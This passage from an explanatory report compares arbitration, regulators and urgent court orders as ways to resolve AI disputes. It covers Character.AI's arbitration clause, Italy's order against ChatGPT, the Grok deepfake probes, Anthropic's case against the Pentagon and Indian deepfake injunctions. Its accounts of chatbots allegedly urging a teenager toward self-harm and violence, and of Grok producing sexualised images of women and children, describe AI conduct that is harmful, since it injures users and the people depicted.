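User Rights publishes anonymised decisions with reasons. These could grow into something like the domain-name case law, but they start from a much weaker position. Panelists in domain disputes have interpreted one short policy for 25 years, whereas a European body often interprets a platform's own rules, which the platform can rewrite next month. Default decisions add nothing to the interpretation of those rules. Appeals Centre Europe also declines disputes about impersonation and copyright, which probably excludes many complaints about deepfakes. The six services it covers are social networks and video platforms, not stand-alone chatbots.

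### Arbitration clauses in AI companies' terms

Most people who use a chatbot accept terms of service they haven't read, so they never meaningfully agree to a dispute forum. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in such terms under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that companies may use these clauses to rule out class actions.

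AI companies differ on whether users must arbitrate disputes. OpenAI's December 2024 US terms required users to arbitrate individually unless they opted out within 30 days of opening an account. Anthropic's and Google's 2025 consumer terms sent disputes to California courts instead. Character.AI's August 2025 terms provided for arbitration by JAMS, a large American arbitration company, and barred class actions and claims more than a year old, according to an automated review by Terms.Law (2026).

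The standard rules of JAMS, an arbitration provider, require it and its arbitrators to keep proceedings and awards confidential. California makes arbitration providers publish basic data on consumer cases, such as who won and how much, but the entries don't include the arbitrators' reasoning. A company that arbitrates hundreds of similar claims can learn which arguments work, while each new claimant starts without that knowledge. A court can set aside an award for fraud, bias or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers, but generally not for legal errors. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot expand that review by contract.

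In December 2024 A.F., a mother in Texas, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged her autistic son to harm himself and had told him that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online. In March 2025 Google and the founders asked the court to send the case to arbitration, arguing that Character.AI's terms bound the parents although they had never signed them (MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025)). The parents answered that the arbitration clause was "buried" and unenforceable against children (MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025)).

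In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), A.F. told a Senate subcommittee that the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She said the defendants had made clear that the family would be stuck in appeals for years if it did not agree to arbitrate. By her account, the family then began an arbitration to have the contract declared void, but the company refused to take part.

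This is one side's version, but long appeals were a real possibility. A company that fails to get a case sent to arbitration can appeal immediately, and since *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the trial judge must pause the lawsuit until that appeal ends.

By October 1, 2025, the family had a partial arbitration award and had asked to return to court, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). Later that month, a magistrate judge let the son's claims resume because the arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover them (Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)). The two sides had spent seven months disputing who should hear the case. When Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia* in January 2026, they also settled four related suits on confidential terms, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI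 & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. News reports at the time listed Texas among the states involved.

The arbitrator's finding helped one family, but the next arbitrator is free to reach the opposite result. Courts also disagree about whether arbitration clauses bind children, but their rulings are public. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025) describes a September 2025 case from the same federal district in which a child was not held to the terms of a drone maker's app. In February 2026, a federal court in California sent a child's claims against the gaming platform Roblox to arbitration, partly because she had kept using it after suing (National Law Review). A parent's lawyer can read both rulings and advise the family to close the child's account before suing.

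### Mass arbitration

Companies usually pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration, which costs them little as long as few customers file. Around 2018, American lawyers began filing thousands of individual claims at once. In February 2020, William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers. DoorDash faced about $9.5 million in fees before any arbitrator had considered a claim. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after more than 75,000 users of its Echo speakers filed demands, many over recordings made by its voice assistant, Alexa.

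Mass filing gives ordinary users some bargaining power, mostly to get a settlement or a return to court. It does not produce rules by itself, because confidential awards don't guide outsiders, however many there are. Many companies have since rewritten their arbitration clauses to group similar claims. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms, when 25 or more claimants with the same or coordinated lawyers file similar demands, the arbitration provider handles them in batches of up to 50.

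Ticketmaster tried something closer to precedent. Under the rules of its chosen provider, New Era ADR, an arbitrator would decide three test cases and then apply the answers on common issues to the remaining claimants. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the arrangement. Claimants would have been bound by rulings from cases in which they had no right to be heard. Courts also apply precedents to people who took no part in the earlier case, but those people can read the decision, argue that their facts differ, and appeal.

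In June 2024, JAMS adopted rules for disputes about AI, which apply when the parties choose them in their contract. Human arbitrators still decide the case. The rules supply a standard confidentiality order and allow only experts to inspect a party's AI system, in a secure environment that the party sets up. These provisions could shorten fights like the one over ChatGPT's logs in the *Times* case. But they also make it easier to keep the evidence secret, and the rules don't provide for publishing the result. The rules therefore suit a dispute between two companies over a failed software contract better than a case that could establish for the public what counts as a defective chatbot.

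### What makes a quick decision useful to others

| Forum | Time to a decision | Public reasons | Effect on later cases | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name panels | About 2 months | Yes | Panels usually follow earlier views | A fresh lawsuit |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal (*Moffatt*) | Filed in 2023, decided February 2024 | Yes | Persuasive only | Limited judicial review |
| Copyright Claims Board | 518 days on average | Yes | Congress bars citation | Very narrow |
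| EU platform bodies | 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe | Some bodies | No formal effect | Users can still sue |
| Consumer arbitration of AI claims | 7 months to settle the forum in A.F.'s case | Rarely | None | Very narrow |

Arbitration can set precedent only if awards are published with reasons and later arbitrators have an incentive to consider them. In *Arbitral Precedent* (2007), Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, a Swiss arbitrator and law professor, found that only about 15% of the international commercial awards she examined cited another arbitral award. At the Court of Arbitration for Sport, nearly every award since 2003 did. Commercial arbitrators interpret a different contract each time, while sports arbitrators apply the same doping and eligibility rules to athletes who expect equal treatment. The court's special panels at the Olympic Games aim to decide within 24 hours, so speed does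 not rule out a body of case law.

Dispute panels can become consistent with little appellate review. Domain-name panels became fairly consistent even though courts rarely review their decisions and apply national law when they do. WIPO's published guide provided much of the consistency that an appeals court otherwise would. Appeal matters more for testing whether a consistent rule is correct. Panelists who all lean towards trademark owners can agree with one another for decades, and the ruling in *Barcelona.com* helped one registrant without changing the policy for anyone else.

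AI disputes lack the kind of shared text that lets panels build precedent. A claim over a chatbot's advice might turn on Texas product liability law or on one company's terms of service, and the next claim on something else. Panels could still build case law on a narrow question that recurs in the same form, such as whether an AI service must take down a cloned voice, if companies first accepted a common standard and agreed to publish every decision. But a company that expects to lose under that standard has a strong reason to stay out. Respondents before the Copyright Claims Board were likewise free to opt out, and some did.

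## Can regulators act faster than courts?

A regulator can act against an AI company without the company's consent and without waiting for an injured person to sue. Many regulators can also order a company to act or stop through an expedited agency proceeding, which is urgent or has a deadline, and some can do so before hearing the company's side. The same regulator may need years to impose a fine. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used both an expedited proceeding and a fine against OpenAI.

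### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets national authorities limit data processing temporarily. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

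The Garante's president signed the order alone under an internal rule for urgent matters, and the board approved it on April 8, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Besides the breach, the Garante objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had any legal basis for training on personal data.

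The lawyer Carlo Blengino complained on a mailing list that the president had given no reason why the matter could not wait for the board to meet (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). He had a point, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and OpenAI had already fixed the fault. Most of the objections were therefore no more urgent in late March than in January. The missing age check is the best argument for haste, because children could use the service every day.

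On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by April 30, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to training on that data, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy 29 days after the order, on April 28.

The penalty came 19 months after the urgent order. The Garante adopted a €15 million fine on November 2, 2024, and announced it on December 20. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis and had failed to report the breach, among other violations. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign across the Italian media.

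The Court of Rome suspended the Italian Data Protection Authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, but the judge considered only the first, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court held on that ground that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI.

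Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", when a company has its main European base in one EU country, that country's authority leads on cases that cross borders. OpenAI had no EU base in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024 it made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, nine months before the Garante adopted the fine.

A company can have ordinary commercial reasons for opening an office in Dublin, and the one-stop shop spares it 27 separate investigations. But if moving its base can end a well-advanced case, a company under investigation benefits from delay. Three years after the urgent order, the Garante had no valid penalty, and no court had decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training.

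No court annulled the urgent order itself, because OpenAI complied with it. In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It had asked the chatbot's makers for information only days earlier, and they had replied that European law did not apply to them.

### Cruise and Tesla in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) provides a cleaner comparison, because one agency handled both cases under the law of one state.

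On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service in California, and General Motors gave up the business in December 2024.

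California's DMV had been investigating Tesla's marketing since 2021. In July 2022 it filed formal accusations that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misled customers about driver-assistance features that need constant supervision. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in 2025. On December 16, 2025, almost 41 months after the accusations, the DMV adopted her finding that "Autopilot" was misleading, according to the agency's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

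Judge Cox had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reported that Tesla stopped using the term in California and lost no sales days. The regulator was no faster than a court here, since the jury in *Benavides*, which also concerned Autopilot, reached its verdict four months before the DMV's decision, in a suit that began the same year as the DMV's inquiry.

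Both companies faced the loss of a licence, so the type of sanction does not explain the difference. The DMV suspended Cruise to protect people from cars that would otherwise have been on the road the next morning, whereas it brought its accusation against Tesla to discipline the company for statements already made to customers.

American constitutional law gives regulators more room to act before a hearing when they are protecting the public than when they are punishing past conduct. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, because it had a strong interest in honest racing and some reliable evidence against him. But it also held that he had a right to a prompt hearing afterwards, which New York had not guaranteed. Regulators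 have no similar justification for fining someone for past conduct before a hearing, because imposing the fine earlier does little to protect the public.

The two cases also required different evidence. The DMV could judge Cruise largely from one crash and the video of it, but to show that Tesla's advertising was deceptive, it had to prove how buyers would understand a feature's name.

The Tesla case does not fit perfectly into the division between protecting and punishing, though. Tesla used the name throughout, so a driver who bought a car in 2024 could be misled in the same way as one who bought in 2021. A quick order against the wording alone, with any discipline decided later, would have suited the complaint better.

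Regulators can suspend a company's permit, as they did with Cruise, only where the company needs one. No American agency licenses chatbots, so Character.AI had no permit to suspend after Sewell Setzer's death.

### Eleven months of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, which also answers users on his social network, X. By December 24, 2025, xAI had given X users a button for editing pictures on the site, including other people's. In the following days, users prompted Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images by January 8, more than 23,000 of them of children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cited that estimate in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*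 (2026) but took no position on the exact number.

The Grok "undressing" controversy is an unusually good test of regulators' speed because authorities around the world had to respond to the same conduct in the same fortnight. The early dates below come mainly from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) and *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

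| Place | First formal step | Days after December 24 | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Notice to X with a 72-hour reporting deadline, January 2 | 9 | Government reportedly dissatisfied with X's reply, January 8 |
| United Kingdom | Regulator demanded an explanation, January 5 | 12 | Investigation narrowed October 14, still open |
| European Union | Order to preserve documents, January 8 | 15 | Investigation since January 26, no outcome by December 3 |
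| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, January 10 | 17 | Access restored on conditions in February |
| Malaysia | Restricted Grok, January 11 | 18 | Access restored January 23 |
| Canada | Opened complaints, January 15 | 22 | Found a violation June 11, companies now report quarterly |
| Brazil | Gave xAI 30 days to stop the images, January 20 | 27 | Found the response insufficient and added duties, February 11 |

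All seven took a first step within four weeks, but some steps were much stronger than others. A written request for an explanation protects nobody by itself. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia took effect at once, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless.

On January 14 xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people and stopped users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this was illegal, without naming those places. No authority had finished a case by then. The two blocks probably contributed to the change, as did press coverage and a request from three US senators that Apple and Google enforce their app-store terms against the apps. However, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog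 warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, a week after first contacting X. Almost eleven months later, it has not issued a provisional decision. Some of the delay comes from limits on its powers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom needs a court order to block a service. Even for an interim order, it must show that the company is probably breaking the law, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full order, according to Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee from Ofcom's head of online safety. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order companies to act in urgent cases, a power close to the one the Garante used in 2023.

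Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could investigate images people shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Act does not generally cover what a chatbot produces for one user.

The European Commission can act early by imposing interim measures. In January it warned that it might impose them on X if the company made no meaningful changes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. The restrictions X introduced on January 14 may have weakened the case for such measures, since the Commission would have to show that users still faced an urgent risk of serious harm.

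Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the Commission's handling of the Grok case will show whether it can enforce the Act at all, since few people doubt that sexual images of children are illegal. X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, which should be fairly easy to prove, so it is harder to see why this part of the case has taken so long. Whether the images are illegal is less clear than Vergnolle suggests. Australia's online-safety regulator said in January that the child-related examples it had reviewed so far did not meet Australia's legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

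Canada's privacy commissioner was the first regulator in the table to publish full findings, 147 days after opening the complaints. The commissioner found that X and xAI had used people's personal information without valid consent, and rejected their argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible. But the commissioner has no power to order a company to do anything (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The companies disputed the findings but agreed to send quarterly reports and independent audits. The lack of binding powers probably helped the commissioner finish quickly, because the companies had less reason to fight over every step.

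### Why penalties take so long

In most legal systems, a regulator must tell a company what it has allegedly done and consider its answer before imposing a penalty. Ofcom must publish provisional findings and give X a full opportunity to reply before it decides. The European Commission must let a company examine the evidence in the Commission's file. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

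Ofcom defends its pace by arguing that a fair process makes the final decision more likely to survive a legal challenge. The annulment in Rome partly supports this view, since one legal error undid three years of work. But the error concerned which authority should decide, and taking more time to hear OpenAI would have made it worse.

Regulators also have to collect the fines they impose. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Online Safety Act, worth over £7 million, to 11 providers. Two of those providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. Griffiths explains that most of the fined services are small and based abroad, and expects larger companies to pay more reliably.

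In the United States, the Constitution also limits which cases regulators can decide themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. It heard the case itself and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy had a right to a jury in federal court, because the claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit, which juries have traditionally heard, and the penalty was meant to punish him.

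An American agency that wants to fine an AI company for deceiving its customers will probably have to sue, and the wait for a trial is typically almost three years. Having to sue may delay the agency less than it seems, because in-house cases can also be slow. The SEC opened its in-house case against Jarkesy in 2013 and did not issue a final order until 2020.

The ruling left standing a 1977 decision that allows a federal commission created for workplace safety cases to impose penalties without a jury. Because the ruling concerned money penalties, it gives a company in Cruise's position no obvious way to challenge an emergency suspension. It may push agencies away from fines and towards orders that stop a practice.

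To speed up cross-border GDPR cases, the EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 that sets deadlines and applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Under a simpler procedure, it will have 12 months in total. The Garante's 19-month case against OpenAI would have exceeded the limit for an ordinary case but not for a complex one. Appeals to national courts add to these times.

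The deadlines will matter most in Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European base. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Grok's images on February 17, 2026, more than a year before the new rules apply.

### Do these orders guide anyone else?

A regulator's order binds only the company that receives it. As with arbitration awards, other companies can learn little from it unless the reasons are public.

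Italy's urgent order affected people outside Italy. To get ChatGPT back online, OpenAI let people throughout Europe object to the use of their data in training. Two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EU's data protection authorities created a joint task force on ChatGPT. In December 2024 their board issued an opinion accepting that developers may, in some circumstances, train on personal data without consent if they pass a test that weighs the developer's interests against people's privacy. The opinion does not bind courts, but privacy regulators across the EU will probably follow it. As in China, a quick local decision led to wider guidance, in this case after about 20 months.

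The later fine could have shown how the law applied to a particular developer. But the Garante removed the decision from its website after the court suspended it, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

Canada's findings aren't binding, but they may prove more useful to other developers because the commissioner published the reasoning in full and addressed an argument that almost any AI company would make. Lawyers abroad still cite *Moffatt* for much the same reason. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises developers that they may remain accountable for foreseeable harmful uses of their systems. Brazil's data protection authority also published its reasons in a technical note, and IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* predicts that the authority's interpretation of the law will reach beyond Grok.

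The blocks in Asia gave much less guidance. Malaysia promised to restore access once X had "effective safeguards", and restored it twelve days later after X added some. Another developer could learn from this that Malaysia will block a chatbot that undresses people, but not which filters would prevent a block. Ofcom also gave less guidance by narrowing its case. It stopped examining whether X had kept pornography from children, because X had fixed the problem, and it made no findings on that point.

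Regulators and legislatures can also write general rules without first deciding a dispute. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. California's legislature banned misleading names for driver-assistance features in 2022, and the ban took effect in January 2023, almost three years before the DMV decided its case against Tesla.

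An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026, while the Commission's Grok case was still open. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are a better answer than enforcing existing ones vigorously. The ban does settle for every developer whether such tools are legal, while the Grok investigation might have settled this for only one. But if a company ignores the ban, a regulator will still have to investigate, hear the company's defence and win any appeal before a fine is final.

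## Can urgent court orders stop AI harms in time?

Judges, like regulators, can act before a case ends by issuing an interim order such as a preliminary injunction. In March 2026, a judge in San Francisco suspended measures by the US president and the Pentagon against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. A year earlier, another judge in the same district refused music publishers an interim order against Anthropic, 16 months after they first asked for it.

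### What a claimant has to show

Suppose the illustrator in San Francisco asks for a preliminary injunction on the day she sues the image generator. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), she has to show that she will probably win, she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships favours her, and the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid after a trial could not make up for it. A jury can award a lost licence fee years later, but paying the victim of a fabricated sexual video would not remove it from people's phones.

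Indian judges use a similar test. They ask whether the claimant has a plausible case, whether refusal would cause irreparable injury, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. English judges usually require only a serious question to be tried, although claimants who want to stop a publication must normally show that they are likely to win.

In an emergency, an American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the defendant, normally for no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and can last until the end of the case, but judges have no general deadline for deciding the request. They often work from written statements instead of live witnesses, and they tend to give short reasons because they are predicting the result of the case. Claimants usually have to put up a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out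 to be wrong.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

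Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. Judge Rita Lin heard argument on March 24 and said that the measures did not seem tailored to the government's stated security concern, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Two days later she granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the measures were probably unlawful, partly because Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

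The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California restored the conditions that existed before February 27 and set the bond at $100. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Judge Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it with an emergency stay. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked for a stay.

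By then the measures had done some damage. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner had moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Wilf-Townsend calls the injunction a fast form of relief and thinks that if the court had refused it and the case had gone on at the usual pace, the result would have been "a sustained wound".

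Lin made the injunction permanent on August 27, less than six months after Anthropic sued. She noted that the government had obeyed the interim order for five months without identifying any harm from it. This is limited evidence that the order was harmless, because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which Lin's order did not cover. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that after the injunction, the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood.

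Challenges under the second statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had filed there too. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they applied almost the same four-part test as Lin and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they gave more weight to the prospect of a court managing the military's choice of AI supplier during a war than to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." They did not consider who was likely to win.

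The D.C. Circuit expedited the full case because Anthropic had raised substantial arguments. The parties filed their briefs within five weeks and argued on May 19. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sat on the panel that refused the stay, dissented, arguing that the statute did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

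Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company has a permanent injunction from a trial court in California but lost in an appeals court in Washington over closely related measures.

The D.C. Circuit refused interim relief but produced a binding rule first, taking 200 days from filing to judgment, compared with 33 months for *Thaler*. The Ninth Circuit paused the appeal against Lin's injunction in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Few AI cases could move as fast as the D.C. Circuit's, because its judges were reviewing a government decision on an existing file. The illustrator, by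 contrast, would need evidence from the AI company's own records.

### Why the music publishers lost

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in Tennessee in October 2023 for training Claude on their song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction on November 16, 2023, and had to ask again on August 1, 2024, after the case moved to California. Judge Eumi Lee refused it on March 25, 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies Concord Music's motion for preliminary injunction* (2025). The publishers waited sixteen months for an answer to their urgent request, while the court in *Bartz* took ten months to give a first ruling on fair use.

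While the publishers' request was pending, Anthropic agreed to part of what they wanted, keeping filters that stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics. Lee therefore had to decide only about training, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. An interim request can lead to relief by agreement even if the judge never grants the request.

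One of Lee's two main objections to an order on training was its scope, which she found "elusive and poorly defined" because the publishers could not say how many songs it would cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). A company that breaks an injunction can be punished for contempt of court, so it has to know exactly which lyrics to leave out.

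Lee also found that the publishers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025). The publishers argued that unlicensed training weakened their position in the market for AI licences. Lee thought this argument was circular, as Chhabria did three months later in the suit against Meta. If the publishers eventually won, Anthropic could pay them the lost fees.

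A shorter list of songs might have met the first objection but not the second. Most copyright owners of books, pictures and music would also face the second objection, because their losses from training are mainly financial. An interim order is therefore a poor way to find out early whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

### Film stars in the Delhi High Court

Deepfakes fit the test for an interim order much better. The claimant can show the judge the video, and the damage grows every hour it stays online.

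Indian High Courts have issued many urgent orders, often on the day of the first hearing. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred 16 defendants, and anyone else who might do the same, from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, face, voice and catchphrase without permission, including through AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh against AI tools that cloned his voice. In September 2025 the Delhi court gave platforms 72 hours to take down listed pages that misused the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's image. Chinese courts can grant similar urgent injunctions under the Civil Code.

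Indian judges can issue "John Doe" orders, which bind people the claimant cannot identify. The claimant gives the court a list of web addresses, and platforms remove the pages without anyone having to find the uploader. Since February 2026, Indian rules have required platforms to remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36.

Most claimants are famous, partly because judges rely heavily on the commercial value of a celebrity's identity. A student whose classmates make a sexual deepfake has a stronger moral claim but no brand to protect, and probably can't afford a High Court lawyer. The courts also can't hear every complaint. In November 2025, a Delhi judge hearing a case brought by the actor Ajay Devgn said that claimants should go to the platforms first.

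### Brazil's elections

Brazil's electoral courts have handled many deepfake cases under strict deadlines. In February 2024, the country's top electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown had agreed. Under the elections law of 1997, someone accused of breaking the campaign rules has 48 hours to answer a complaint, and the judge then has 24 hours to rule. The judge can order the content removed before the answer arrives. Platforms normally get at least a day to comply, but judges can shorten this in exceptional cases. For the 2022 election, the TSE gave platforms two hours to remove false claims about the voting process, and one hour around polling day.

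Demand for these orders grew quickly before the election of October 4, 2026. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that electoral court decisions on deepfakes rose by 356% in 2026, bringing the total since 2020 to 403. It cites a count by a Brazilian research centre and the legal database Jusbrasil. The increase does not show how many posts were removed before many voters saw them, which would be a better measure of success.

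The rule itself took longer to settle. On September 1, 2026, two and a half years after banning deepfakes, the TSE took up a case on the ban that could affect more than 50 suits, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The suits involved different kinds of manipulation, including videos that faked political endorsements and polls that never took place. By then, the vote was a month away and Brazilian judges had been removing posts for two election seasons.

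In July 2026 the TSE announced a public database of its rulings on election disinformation, described in Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Repositório reúne decisões do TSE sobre desinformação eleitoral* (2026). The database could help judges who handle urgent complaints decide similar cases consistently, much as WIPO's guide does for domain-name panels.

### When the judge hears one side

A judge who hears only the claimant can easily order the removal of lawful speech. In March 2024, before hearing Bloomberg's defence, a Delhi trial court ordered it to take down an article about the broadcaster Zee. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court of India set the order aside. It criticised the trial judge for reciting the three parts of the test without explaining how they applied. It also warned that an interim order against a news story can in practice decide the case, because a trial may be years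 away.

In September 2025, another Delhi court, without hearing from the journalists first, ordered them to remove reports about the Adani business group. A government ministry then sent platforms a list of 138 YouTube videos and 83 Instagram posts to take down. Within two weeks, a higher judge lifted the order for four of the journalists because the court had not let them respond.

Neither case involved AI, but a judge who sees only the claimant's list of links will find it just as hard to tell a fraudulent deepfake from a parody. In *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus* (2023), the Delhi High Court heard both sides on whether a fantasy-sports app could use cricketers' names and drawings of them without a licence. It refused the injunction and explained at length why satire, news and art can lawfully use a celebrity's likeness. The Anil Kapoor order, issued five months later, also acknowledged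 that satire and criticism can be lawful, but no defendant had argued the point.

American judges are far more reluctant to restrain speech before trial, because the Supreme Court treats such orders as presumptively unconstitutional. In September 2024, California banned certain deceptive election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued at once, and on October 2 a federal judge blocked most of the law. The order took 15 days, about as long as Lin took in the Anthropic case, but this order let the videos stay online.

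Platforms have little reason to defend a user's post, because removing it costs them almost nothing and ignoring an order can be expensive. A prompt hearing for the user would correct some mistakes, but a user who wants to stay anonymous may not come forward, even if the post was a legitimate joke.

### Napster

The case against the music file-sharing service Napster shows how an early injunction can affect a whole product. Napster launched in June 1999 and let people copy songs from one another's computers. Record companies sued in California that December and asked for a preliminary injunction in June 2000. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel granted it about six weeks later, on July 26. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order two days later, just before it was due to take effect.

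On February 12, 2001, the Ninth Circuit agreed that the record companies would probably win but held that Patel's order was too broad and that the companies would have to tell Napster which songs to block. Patel issued a narrower order in March. Napster could not make its filters reliable enough, went offline in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in 2002. It had attracted tens of millions of users, but the courts stopped it about two years after its launch.

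The injunction worked on Napster because searches ran through the company's own servers, but it did not end file-sharing. Users moved to Kazaa, Grokster and other services that had no central index to switch off, and the Supreme Court did not rule against Grokster until 2005.

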